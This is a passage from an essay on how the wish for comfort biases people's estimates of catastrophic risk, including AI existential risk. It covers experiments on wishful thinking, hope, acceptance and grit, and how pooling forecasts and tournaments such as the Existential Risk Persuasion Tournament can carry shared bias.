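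The size of the stakes made little difference to the bias. In the first three experiments, people were no less biased when the payment for a correct answer was up to 200 times larger, although they reported concentrating harder. Larger threatened losses made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias. Ambiguity increased the bias in all of the first four experiments.

In the dots task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Those who sometimes counted became less biased when the payment rose. Higher payment seems to have helped only when it led people to get better evidence.

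### How a comfortable estimate forms

People take much longer to estimate the risk of a catastrophe than to judge a striped pattern. Krizan and Windschitl discuss the psychologist Ziva Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a reasonable justification for it. They may begin by choosing which evidence to look at. Engelmann and colleagues note that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to be tested for it, but field data like these can't show that a wish to avoid anxiety is the cause.

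People can also examine bad news more critically than good news. Kunda found that people judge a research claim less convincing if it would be bad news for them. Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% credence in catastrophe and reads three reassuring test reports, each of which should halve the odds, and three alarming ones, each of which should double them. Together the reports should leave the credence at 10%. If the engineer finds flaws in two of the alarming reports and disregards those reports, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 36, and the credence falls to 2.7%. Both objections may be correct, since every test has flaws, but the engineer made a mistake by looking less hard for flaws in the reassuring reports.

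A similar bias arises if the engineer rechecks the calculations whenever they give an alarming answer and stops when they give a reassuring one. The engineer will then correct the errors that made the risk look too high and keep the ones that made it look too low.

A person's identity can guide all of these choices. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options from a buffet*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) writes that his views on AI are strongly influenced by "the type of guy I'd be if I held a given belief". He is upbeat, likes markets and thinks technology has made life far better. He is therefore drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange but won't endanger human survival, a future he feels emotionally ready for. When he walks past his local bookstore, the risk seems shallow and unreal. He concludes that this is mostly because thinking about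 catastrophe doesn't fit the person he wants to be. He thinks the same impulse would have led him to play down the world wars before they happened.

Masley suspects that many people share this motive, but one man's introspection can't show how common it is. He also describes overcoming it in early 2020. About a week and a half before his school closed, he began telling his pupils to take their belongings home every day because he expected Covid-19 to shut the school. By then, he says, the trends had become too obvious to ignore. His account fits the finding that bias grows with ambiguity, and it suggests that people with his temperament may find a risk from AI harder to take seriously than an epidemic whose cases they can count.

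### From shocks and football to global catastrophe

Some features of a global catastrophe should make wishful thinking more likely than it was in these studies. The evidence about catastrophe is far more ambiguous than a tilted pattern. The football fans stayed too optimistic even though they saw results every week, and people who forecast extinction get no results until it is too late. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that the prospect of being proved wrong restrains wishful thinking. If so, that restraint is weak here, because after an extinction nobody would be left to notice that a forecast had been too optimistic.

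Other features suggest the opposite. The shocks were seconds away, while a catastrophe may be decades away and frighten people only now and then. People are also most optimistic about themselves. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, sum up the usual attitude as "The future will be great, especially for me", but "especially for me" offers no comfort about an event that would kill everyone. An engineer could still be especially optimistic about their own laboratory and expect a rival's system to be the one that fails.

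Larger losses made no clear difference to the bias in Engelmann's experiments, so we also shouldn't assume that a far larger loss would produce a far larger bias. These studies make it likely that some low estimates of the probability of catastrophe are wishful, but they don't show how many are, or whether the usual error is one percentage point or ten.

### Motives for pessimism

People can want a high estimate too. A researcher who became well known for warning about a danger may lose status if it turns out to be small. In a group of friends who all say 50%, someone who says 5% may seem disloyal or naive. An alarming number also attracts more attention than a reassuring one.

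Pessimism can also protect people from disappointment. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* reports that people whose lives turned out less satisfying than they had expected tended to be less satisfied afterwards, while people whose lives exceeded their expectations were no more satisfied. On those figures, it is safer to expect too little than too much. Engelmann and colleagues found that some participants leaned towards expecting the loss, and that individual leanings were fairly stable between the two halves of the trials. Among participants who found the instructions easy enough to follow, those who said they prepare for the worst to avoid being let down showed less wishful thinking.

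Pessimism can make setbacks such as the collapse of treaty talks less disappointing, though it can't protect anyone from disappointment at their own extinction. Pessimists can check whether they are guarding against disappointment by noticing how they react to good news. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and feels deflated when a safety test goes well may have wanted the high number for some reason other than the evidence.

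A high estimate of the risk, like a low one, doesn't prove that someone had a motive for believing it. Masley also tried to show pupils that they could be very concerned about climate change without believing it would destroy society within a few years. Pupils who did expect such a collapse may have enjoyed the drama, but they may just as easily have trusted a bad source.

### What a motive says about a forecast

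Suppose your credence in a catastrophe is 10%, and you lower it after an engineer tells you the risk is 2%. You then learn that the engineer would have said 2% whatever the test results had been. Your credence should return to 10% but not rise above it, because a forecast that doesn't depend on the evidence gives you no reason to move in either direction. If the engineer also gave an argument for 2%, you can still judge the argument on its merits.

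People who disagree about AI do give arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. It then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 7,526 had conflicting conclusions. Causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the underlying disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the disagreements. Current facts accounted for another 19% of the disagreements and values for 11%.

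For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and podcast guests may not state their real reasons. The study's results could reflect either motivated reasoning or disagreement without any motive. The evidence is most ambiguous for forecasts and causal claims about a new technology, so motives can influence people most there, but careful people with no motive would also disagree most about those questions. In either case, asking LeCun and Yampolskiy why they expect gradual or sudden progress is more useful than speculating about what each would like to be true.

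### Whether optimism makes people better off

A biased belief may still be good for the person who has it. Taylor and Brown made the best-known case for this. They argued that mentally healthy people tend to think too highly of themselves, overestimate their control over events and expect too much of the future, while mildly depressed people are often more balanced. They linked these illusions to happiness, caring about others and productive work. People who expect to succeed work longer and harder, so they may succeed more often even when the odds are poor.

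Taylor and Brown acknowledged that the evidence linking illusions to good moods was largely correlational, and that happiness could also make people optimistic. They did have some experimental support. In one study, people who were led to credit themselves for a success and blame the task for a failure felt better afterwards. When the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block criticised the theory in 1994, Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that the critics had concentrated on three pages about how common illusions are, and not on the later discussion of whether they help.

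De Meza and Dawson followed the same 1,601 people in Britain for 18 years. In a yearly survey, participants said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and how their finances had changed since the year before. De Meza and Dawson compared each person's average expectation with their average result. Realists had the highest long-run well-being. The most optimistic people's well-being was 13.5% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the most pessimistic people's was 21.8% lower.

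The study is long, and it measures optimism unusually well because it compares people's expectations with what happened to them. But it compares different people with one another, so it can't rule out that unhappiness or a chaotic life made some of them bad at forecasting. It also covers only household finances.

De Meza and Dawson suggest that repeated disappointment and bad decisions may be what harms optimists. However, someone who wrongly puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 2% instead of 10% will probably never be disappointed. If they also have little influence over the risk, their own decisions may suffer very little. A private citizen could therefore get more comfort from optimism about extinction than from optimism about next year's income, with less harm to themselves. The harm would fall mostly on other people, so a survey of the optimist's own well-being would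 not measure it.

### When motivated optimism could be worth having

The most promising defence of motivated optimism is that it helps people persist. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) optimistic about optimism*, found that people recommend more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making one, and that they expect it to help most when effort strongly affects the result. People may be wrong about this, but these situations are a sensible place to look for a benefit.

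Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and has a 10% chance of happening. An engineer is starting a long, tedious repair that would reduce the chance to 5%. A realistic engineer has a 50% chance of finishing the repair. An engineer who is 90% sure of finishing will work harder, and so has a 60% chance. A backup system is also available for 3 units and would halve whatever risk remains.

| Engineer | Chance of finishing the repair | Backup installed | Expected loss, including the backup |
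|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 50% | Yes | 6.75 |
| Optimist who decides about the backup | 60% | No | 7.0 |
| Optimist whose company has already installed it | 60% | Yes | 6.5 |

An optimistic engineer who has to decide about the backup rejects it. Being 90% sure that the repair will succeed, the engineer puts the remaining risk at 5.5%, which means the backup would save only 2.75 units. Rejecting the backup is a mistake, and it does more harm than the extra effort does good. Optimism therefore helps only when the engineer no longer controls the decision about the backup.

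Even then, the useful belief is "I will finish this repair", not "the catastrophe is unlikely", because someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to persist with tedious work to prevent it. Taylor and Brown's evidence about persistence therefore gives people much more reason to be confident in their own efforts than to hold a low p(doom).

The defence also requires the optimism to stay within useful limits. Theories like Brunnermeier and Parker's imply that people become more realistic when accuracy matters more. Engelmann's participants mostly didn't. Their bias shrank when they gathered better evidence, not just because a mistake would be more expensive. If wishful thinking is that automatic, an engineer can't rely on having enough of it to keep working but not so much that they overlook a warning. A colleague who doesn't share the engineer's hopes would need to watch the test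 results and have the authority to stop the work.

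## Hope, acceptance and resolve without a changed credence

The optimistic engineer needed someone else to decide about the backup, because the belief that made them work harder also made the backup look unnecessary. If something other than a belief could motivate the extra effort, the engineer could both do the repair and decide about the backup. The main candidates are acceptance, hope and resolve.

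### Planning on success while insuring against failure

Around 1990 the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman developed the idea of acceptance, which means treating a claim as true when making plans, whatever one's credence in it. People can decide to accept a claim much more easily than they can decide to believe it, and they can accept it for one purpose but not another.

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, borrows an example from Bratman. A homeowner has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder and follows the usual advice to plan everything else as if the bill will be $110,000. The owner may still think $100,000 is the more likely figure. In theory, the owner could attach a heavier loss to going over budget and recalculate, but few people know their own probabilities and values well enough to do this. A fixed assumption also saves the owner from changing the plan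 whenever the price of a material falls.

The engineer can do the same in the hopeful direction. The repair and the 3-unit backup are the same as before, and a realistic engineer has a 50% chance of finishing the repair. When planning the work, the engineer accepts that they will finish, so they order parts for the last stage, book time for the final tests and train an assistant on the new design. When deciding about the backup, they use their credence instead. If this way of working raises the chance of finishing to 60%, as the optimist's belief did, and the engineer has evidence of the effect, they can raise their credence to 60% too. The backup saves 3.5 units, so they install it, and the total expected loss is 6.5 units, the same as the optimist's best result.

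Acceptance has to stop where a decision depends on whether the claim is true. If the engineer orders parts for a repair that fails, the company is left with some spare parts. But suppose the engineer has a credence of 98% that a system is safe, and releasing it would gain 10 units if it is safe and lose 1,000 if it is faulty. The expected value of release is −10.2 units, but someone who accepted at the release meeting that the system was safe would calculate a gain of 10.

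Someone deciding whether to take on a project also needs the real odds. Morton and Paul (2019) point out in *Grit* that the classic examples of acceptance involve either low stakes or caution. You may believe that a tall ladder is sound and still plan as if it might not be, because a fall would be so bad. Accepting that you will become a celebrated novelist, while thinking it very unlikely, is more like climbing a ladder you believe is broken. This is a good objection to using acceptance to choose a career, but the engineer doesn't need acceptance to choose the repair, only to help organise the work. At a 50% chance of finishing, the repair already reduces the expected loss by 2.5 units, which may well justify doing it.

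### What hope adds to a credence

Hope may do more to help someone sleep than ordering parts for a repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard account is that hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. Most versions set no minimum probability, so an engineer can hope that a catastrophe won't happen whether her credence in it is 10% or 95%. But many philosophers think the account leaves something out, because two people can have the same desire and credence while one hopes and the other despairs.

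Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, adds that hoping involves mental imaging, which means spending some time imagining what the desired outcome would be like. Someone who would like a favourite singer to visit their town but hardly ever thinks about it isn't hoping for it. Mental imaging can provide a rest from worry, strengthen a person's resolve and lead them to notice new ways of getting what they want. The engineer could spend the last minutes of the evening picturing the next ten years passing safely. They already think this is 90% likely, so picturing it requires no change in their credence, and it may bring some of the comfort they wanted from a 2% credence in catastrophe.

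However, Bovens warns that hoping makes wishful thinking harder to resist. Vivid images can lead people to confuse fantasy with reality. People also notice that hope helps them jump across a creek, and then mistakenly expect it to improve the weather for a picnic. Hope can also make people complacent, as when someone hopes a blotch on their skin is harmless and doesn't get it checked. A higher credence in the good outcome is therefore a likely side effect of hope, though not part of hope as Bovens defines it. The engineer could guard against this by writing down an estimate and changing it only when new evidence arrives.

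The same book distinguishes hoping from being hopeful, which includes assuming that things will turn out well. A person at the bedside of someone very ill may stop being hopeful as the test results get worse and still go on hoping.

Pettit includes something like that assumption in his definition of hope. He defines substantial hope as acting as if the desired outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening. This mirrors the homeowner's precaution, but it guards against losing heart. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they hardly try, and their chance then falls below 10%. By acting as if the prospects were better, they can keep it at 10%. Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because hopeful people can openly admit what they are doing and why.

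Of these accounts, Pettit's comes closest to reintroducing a raised credence. An engineer who acted as if the risk were 2% in *every* decision would turn down the same worthwhile precautions as someone who believed the figure. Pettit also allows hopeful people to ask others not to take them through the discouraging evidence. That may be sensible for a patient, but a safety engineer's job is to hear that evidence. This kind of hope is safe only if it is limited to some plans, as the homeowner's assumption is.

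Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually see themselves as acting as if their chances were better. They take the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try. A review of Martin's book *How We Hope* describes two patients, Alan and Bess, who join a medical trial that offers a slim chance of a cure. They want the cure equally and agree about the odds. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says the slim chance motivates her. In Martin's terms, Bess treats that chance as permitting her to act on her desire for a cure, and the desire as a reason to act.

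Martin's account leaves the credence unchanged. An engineer could say, "This treaty has a 10% chance of working, and that's enough for me to help draft it." Others can check whether 10% is enough. If a working treaty would prevent a loss of 100 units, drafting it is worth up to 10 units of effort. The account is less useful to people already in despair, because it describes what Bess does without explaining how they could start doing it.

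In *Pragmatic Encroachment, Religious Belief and Practice*, Rizzieri (2013) similarly argues, against James, that when people are uncertain about religion, the norms of belief and action favour hoping over believing.

In groups, hope can also produce evidence. In the earlier race between two laboratories, holding back was worthwhile only if a laboratory's credence that its rival would also hold back was above two thirds. If that credence is 50%, a laboratory that privately acts as if its rival will hold back has an expected value of zero, compared with 2.5 units from racing. But Pettit thinks groups often overcome such doubts by ceremonially agreeing to act on the hopeful assumption. If both laboratories publicly committed to holding back, each would learn something about the other, and their credences could rise above two thirds for ordinary evidential reasons.

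### Resolving against the odds

Hope may seem too weak when success depends on your own persistence. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) describes someone who decides to quit smoking after reading that most ex-smokers tried several times, often eight to ten, before quitting for good. This person has no reason to think they are different, so if they believe they will succeed this time, they believe against the evidence. But if they tell their family, "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", they don't seem to have made a serious decision. People who know the divorce rate face a similar problem when they promise to stay married for life.

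Marušić rejects acceptance as a solution. One difficulty is that someone who thinks they will probably smoke again has no obvious reason to act as if they won't, such as by moving their restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. They should plan for a relapse instead. His own view is that when an action is up to us, we should judge the belief that we will do it by the standards of practical reasoning. If it is rational to decide to quit, it is also rational to believe that you will. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) says more cautiously that our practical reasons for doing something partly determine whether we can rationally believe that we will.

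This does defend believing against the evidence, but only about a person's own actions. Even if the engineer may believe "I will keep working on this repair", the repair's success depends on the technology, and whether a catastrophe happens also depends on many other people. Morton and Paul argue that the restriction excludes nearly every case that requires grit. Marušić defines something as up to you if you won't fail as long as you keep trying. A student starting a PhD usually doesn't know whether trying will be enough, and can be fully committed without believing that it will.

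People who rely on a promise also need to know how likely it is to be kept. In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić explains why he thinks that promising only to try is a kind of bad faith. His view is plausible for wedding vows. But if an engineer has finished about half of similar repairs on time, "I'll do everything I can, and I finish about half of these on time" serves the company better than "I'll finish it on time", because only the first would prompt the company to pay for a backup.

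### Grit and slower updating

Morton and Paul look for a way to persevere without believing things because it is useful to. In their view, people often give up on difficult goals they still value just as much because setbacks convince them that they won't succeed. Someone with grit needs stronger evidence before reaching that conclusion. A student who hasn't chosen a subject might reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once they have committed to physics, a single bad exam shouldn't be enough to make them quit.

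The argument depends on permissivism, the view that more than one response to the same evidence can be reasonable. If there are several reasonable policies for how much to change one's mind after bad news, people may choose among them partly for practical reasons, and a policy that protects against premature despair is better for someone with a hard goal. A bad exam should still affect how the committed student studies, and if bad results continue, the student should at some point sharply lower their expectations.

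For outright beliefs, this is a policy for handling evidence, not a licence to believe what is useful. Morton and Paul leave others to work out the details for credences, where the distinction is harder to maintain, but they intend the policy to apply there too. Suppose the engineer starts with a 50% credence that the repair will succeed, and each setback is 1.5 times as likely if the repair will fail as if it will succeed. An engineer who updates after each setback drops to 40%, then 31%, then 23%. One who waits for the third setback stays at 50% and then drops to 23%. After two setbacks, the second engineer's credence is 19 percentage points higher. Unless the evidence permits both figures, the policy has left the second engineer with an unsupported credence until the third setback.

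The engineer could be just as persistent by updating after every setback but deciding in advance to review the project only after the third. Morton and Paul reject a flat refusal to reconsider, since quitting is often the right choice, but a scheduled review still allows reconsideration, and an alarming result could bring it forward. Their main reason for slowing the updating itself is that even a temporary belief that the prospects are dim can make going on seem pointless. If the engineer would react that way, the scheduled review might fail where slower updating would work. Otherwise, the engineer gains nothing by leaving the credence out of date.

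Slower updating also can't lower anyone's credence from 10% to 2%. Morton and Paul say that commitment changes only how people respond to *new* evidence. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one. An engineer whose evidence already supports a 10% credence in catastrophe is in the same position. At most, this policy could delay a rise from 10% to 15% when a warning arrives, and a safety team should not want that delay. The engineer can update slowly about whether the repair will succeed, but a colleague who isn't committed to the repair should judge whether the system is safe.

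*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this account has trouble coordinating a person's deliberation before and after a commitment. A company choosing between two repairs could face a practical form of this problem. If one engineer has committed to the first repair and nobody has committed to the second, the same test failure will lower the estimate for the second more than for the first.

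Grit also isn't good for everyone. Morton and Paul describe a low-income student who persists with a class, fails it, loses his funding and has to leave college. Someone for whom failure would be so damaging may do better to stay alert to bad news even after committing. Much the same is true of a team whose safety project uses up the only time available before a release.

### Popper's duty and Yudkowsky's dignity

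Late in life, the philosopher Karl Popper said that optimism is a duty. He meant that people should work for a better world instead of prophesying evil, because nobody can foretell the course of history and everyone shares responsibility for it. This doesn't require expecting things to go well, so an engineer can do it at any credence in catastrophe below 100%. Popper's advice is less helpful about what the engineer should say. Even if the future is open, test results can make one outcome much more likely than another, and an engineer who kept a high estimate private for fear of prophesying evil would leave others less able to prevent a catastrophe. A conditional warning, such as "60% if we do nothing", seems compatible with the duty.

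Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a motive for people with far worse odds in his April 2022 essay "Death with Dignity". The title presented it as a new strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, which was an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises it as saying that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for aligning AI, and that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, with dying with dignity as their frame of mind. On this view, a person earns dignity by improving the odds, even if humanity probably won't survive.

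Log odds make small improvements look worthwhile when survival is unlikely. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, a gain of about one bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds just as much to the chance of survival but gains only about 0.06 bits. Using log odds does no harm if people work out the overall chance of survival first and then convert it, because the two rise together. But averaging the bits across possible outcomes can mislead. Suppose the chance starts at 1%, and one project would certainly raise it to 2%, while another has a 30% chance of raising it to 6% and otherwise does nothing. The second gives the better overall chance, 2.5%, but the first gains more bits on average, about 1.0 against 0.8. Dignity can motivate people, but they should choose projects by the overall chance of survival.

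Yudkowsky rejects raising one's estimate to keep up morale. He also thinks that someone who acts as if a favourite plan will work, because everyone will die if it doesn't, has stopped planning for the real world. A plan that depends on three convenient assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is designed for a world with a probability of 0.8%. This is a serious warning about Pettit's kind of hope, and about acceptance that spreads from a project's details to the choice between projects.

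Ladish grants the bleak premises for the sake of argument but finds the framing "demotivating and depressing" and doubts that it would help him improve the odds. He prefers a phrase from card games, where losing players "play to their outs" by choosing the moves that would win if the right card came up. Both slogans are compatible with the same credence, so a person can choose between them based entirely on which helps them work.

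### Whether people can keep going at low odds

All these proposals face the objection that few people can work hard for something they expect to fail. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* accepts that people facing very low odds often do nothing, even when some action would improve their chances. It says the ideal remedy would be to change this feature of one's psychology, but that the historical record suggests this is really hard.

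The available evidence partly supports the objection. Morton and Paul cite a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker of spatial reasoning tests, on which men usually score higher than women. The gap effectively disappeared when participants had to answer every question, which suggests that less confident people had been giving up on questions they could have answered. But the remedy didn't require anyone to become more confident. A safety team could similarly require each engineer to finish an agreed set of tests before anyone may propose abandoning a repair.

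Studies of grit are harder to interpret. People who score highly on perseverance questionnaires are more likely to complete the gruelling first summer at the West Point military academy, and they do better in the American national spelling contest. However, Morton and Paul note that a later review of many such studies gives reasons to doubt how large the effect is. A grit score also doesn't show whether someone persevered despite knowing the odds or because they misjudged them. The smoking figures have the same limitation, because they cover only people who eventually succeeded after repeated failures, and some may have been sure each time that this attempt would work.

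None of these studies compares people who know their chances are low with people who have talked themselves into thinking their chances are better. Researchers could give everyone the same difficult task and the same true odds, teach one group to plan as if they will succeed and another to believe they will, and see who lasts longer and who notices when it is time to stop.

People discouraged by low odds can choose a nearer goal. Morton and Paul accept that some people achieve difficult things by concentrating on small daily tasks, though they think this usually takes a good deal of luck. An engineer with a 90% credence in catastrophe may still be 80% confident of completing this week's test, and can work towards that without changing either credence.

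## How motivated credences distort combined forecasts

A credence held for comfort can mislead people other than the person who holds it. Companies and governments that need to estimate a catastrophic risk usually ask several people and pool their probabilities into a single estimate, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Many do, but an error that most of the forecasters share remains in the pooled estimate.

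### What averaging removes

Suppose N forecasters estimate the same risk. Each estimate contains a shared error, b, and an individual error. The individual errors average zero, have a standard deviation of s, and are independent of one another. Averaging N copies of the shared error still gives b, but the variance of the average individual error is only s²/N. The mean squared error of the average forecast is therefore

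b² + s²/N.

Suppose a wish for good news lowers every forecaster's estimate by 3 percentage points, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A single forecaster then has a mean squared error of 9 + 25, or 34. Averaging ten forecasters reduces it to 11.5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 9.25, but no number of forecasters can bring it below 9. Averaging three forecasters without the shared error would give 8.3.

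A large panel can also make a biased estimate look more reliable than it is. With a hundred forecasters, the standard error is half a point, so the average would seem accurate to within about a point when it was 3 points too low. Forecasters also tend to read the same articles and listen to the same colleagues. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average levels off at 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, however many people join the panel.

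### When four people in ten want good news

Often only some forecasters share a motive. Suppose ten engineers have evidence that supports a 10% credence in catastrophe, but four of them have talked themselves down to 1%. The arithmetic mean of the ten reports is 6.4%. Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds (the tenth root of their product), and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 4.1%. The median, the midpoint of the ranked reports, is still 10%.

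| Engineers reporting 1% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 4.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1% |

The precaution costs 3 units and halves a risk of losing 100, so it is worth taking at any credence above 6%. With four optimists, the arithmetic mean is just above 6%, while the geometric mean of odds gives a credence below it, so the manager's choice of method can decide whether the company takes the precaution.

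The geometric mean of odds is especially sensitive to very low estimates. If nine engineers report 10% and one reports 0.01%, the combined forecast is 5.2%, compared with 9.0% using the arithmetic mean. A single report of zero makes the combined forecast zero. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to very high estimates. If nine people report 1% and one reports 90%, the arithmetic mean is 9.9%, while the geometric mean of odds gives only about 2%.

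These differences also show up in published figures. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, combined estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster using a geometric mean of probabilities, and got 2.6%. The arithmetic mean would have been 4.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a very similar question, the median was about 50%. People who go to such events probably worry more than most, so the choice of whom to ask can matter even more than the choice of average.

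### Why opposite motives may not cancel out

Optimists and alarmists would balance each other only by luck, because the right number of people would have to exaggerate by the right amount. In the example, one of the six accurate engineers could restore the arithmetic mean to 10% by reporting 46%, but the geometric mean of odds would still be only 5%. Most staff at a company about to release a product may want the risk to be low, while most staff at an organisation that campaigns against the product may have a stake in the risk being high. If an analyst pooled both groups, the result would depend largely on how many people from each had replied.

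Members of one organisation may also pick up a motive from each other. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models a team working on a joint project, whose members all see the same public news about it. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and act accordingly, or deny it and stay hopeful. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, denial relieves dread now at the risk of a worse decision. Nobody in Bénabou's model has private information, so nobody is copying a colleague who knows more.

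Suppose the project has turned out to be dangerous. An engineer loses 2 units by carrying on with it, and another 8 if all their colleagues carry on. An engineer who accepts the news has nothing left to dread if the colleagues have also accepted it and stopped, but has to live with an expected loss of 8 units that they can't prevent if the colleagues are in denial. Denial adds 2 units to the engineer's real loss either way, but it relieves much more dread when everyone else is in denial. Bénabou therefore concludes that denial is contagious when it harms other people, and calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. If people depend on one another enough, a team could settle into either realism or denial on the same evidence.

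When other people's optimism is helpful, it discourages further denial. Hopeful colleagues who put extra effort into a worthwhile repair improve everyone's prospects, which makes the bad news easier to accept. If Bénabou is right, the mechanism he describes spreads the belief that a real danger is small, but not confidence in useful work, which is the kind of optimism most worth having.

Managers usually affect their staff more than the staff affect them, so in Bénabou's model both realism and denial spread from managers to staff. Fifty employees who took their view from the same director would add little to a pooled forecast beyond the director's own opinion.

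The model shows how denial could spread but doesn't measure how often it does. Bénabou cites a finding that managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy homes at the peak of the housing bubble, which suggests that their optimism was sincere. But when the article appeared, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and much of the evidence came from case studies and official inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the Columbia space shuttle.

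### Nobody collects after an extinction

Forecasters of ordinary events can profit by correcting a shared bias. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a combined probability estimate. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts from four such markets. Events happened about as often as their prices implied, despite some systematic biases.

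These incentives for honest forecasting fail when the question is about extinction. Suppose a tournament's organisers promise to pay forecasters according to the Brier score, a strictly proper rule, but can pay only if humanity survives. Forecasters would then never be penalised for understating the risk. A forecaster who reports a probability c of extinction loses c² if humanity survives, so the most profitable report is zero, whatever the forecaster thinks.

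A prediction market doesn't solve the problem. Consider a ticket that pays $100 in ten years if humanity is still alive. For someone who would otherwise save the money until then, the ticket is a bargain at any price below $100, because savings would also be worthless if humanity went extinct. The price could therefore stay close to $100 even if every trader had a 10% credence in extinction.

A worried person could instead borrow money now, spend it, and promise to repay $100 in ten years if anyone is still alive. At an interest rate of 4%, a lender with a credence of 10% should offer about $61, and one with a credence of 2% about $66. But raising the interest rate by one percentage point would lower either offer by about $6, so the size of such a loan would be weak evidence of what either person believed.

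### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to pool estimates of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered up to 172 questions and had incentives to share their best arguments during discussion.

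According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the forecasting tournament, cautions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people handle small numbers.

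Neither group substantially changed the other's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but makes more sense if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views once there was less risk that events would embarrass them. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

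The first of these findings can be explained without motivated reasoning, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2045 should give a high figure for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024. The mistake about other participants is harder to explain innocently, because it was about the views of people in the same tournament. But a person whose friends all worry about AI could make it without wanting AI to be dangerous. The lack of movement doesn't show which group was further from the truth, because people can search for confirming evidence to defend a low figure as easily as a high one.

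*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in spring 2023. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

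The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. They mostly disagreed about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics who only wanted reassurance would probably not have given 30%, although a disaster centuries away is much easier to live with.

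The Institute raised motivated thinking as one possible explanation, along with differences in worldview that people find hard to put into words. One reader replied that AI safety researchers have the stronger motive, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster could move from 0.1% to 2% or 3% without losing much. This reply has some merit, but superforecasters also have reputations built on expecting the world to change slowly.

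Waiting for results will not settle the matter soon. If the concerned group's 20% came from a constant yearly risk, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 97% on their view and nearly 100% on the sceptics'. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would end such a decade only about 51% confident that the sceptics were right.

### Why underestimating AI progress doesn't prove a motive

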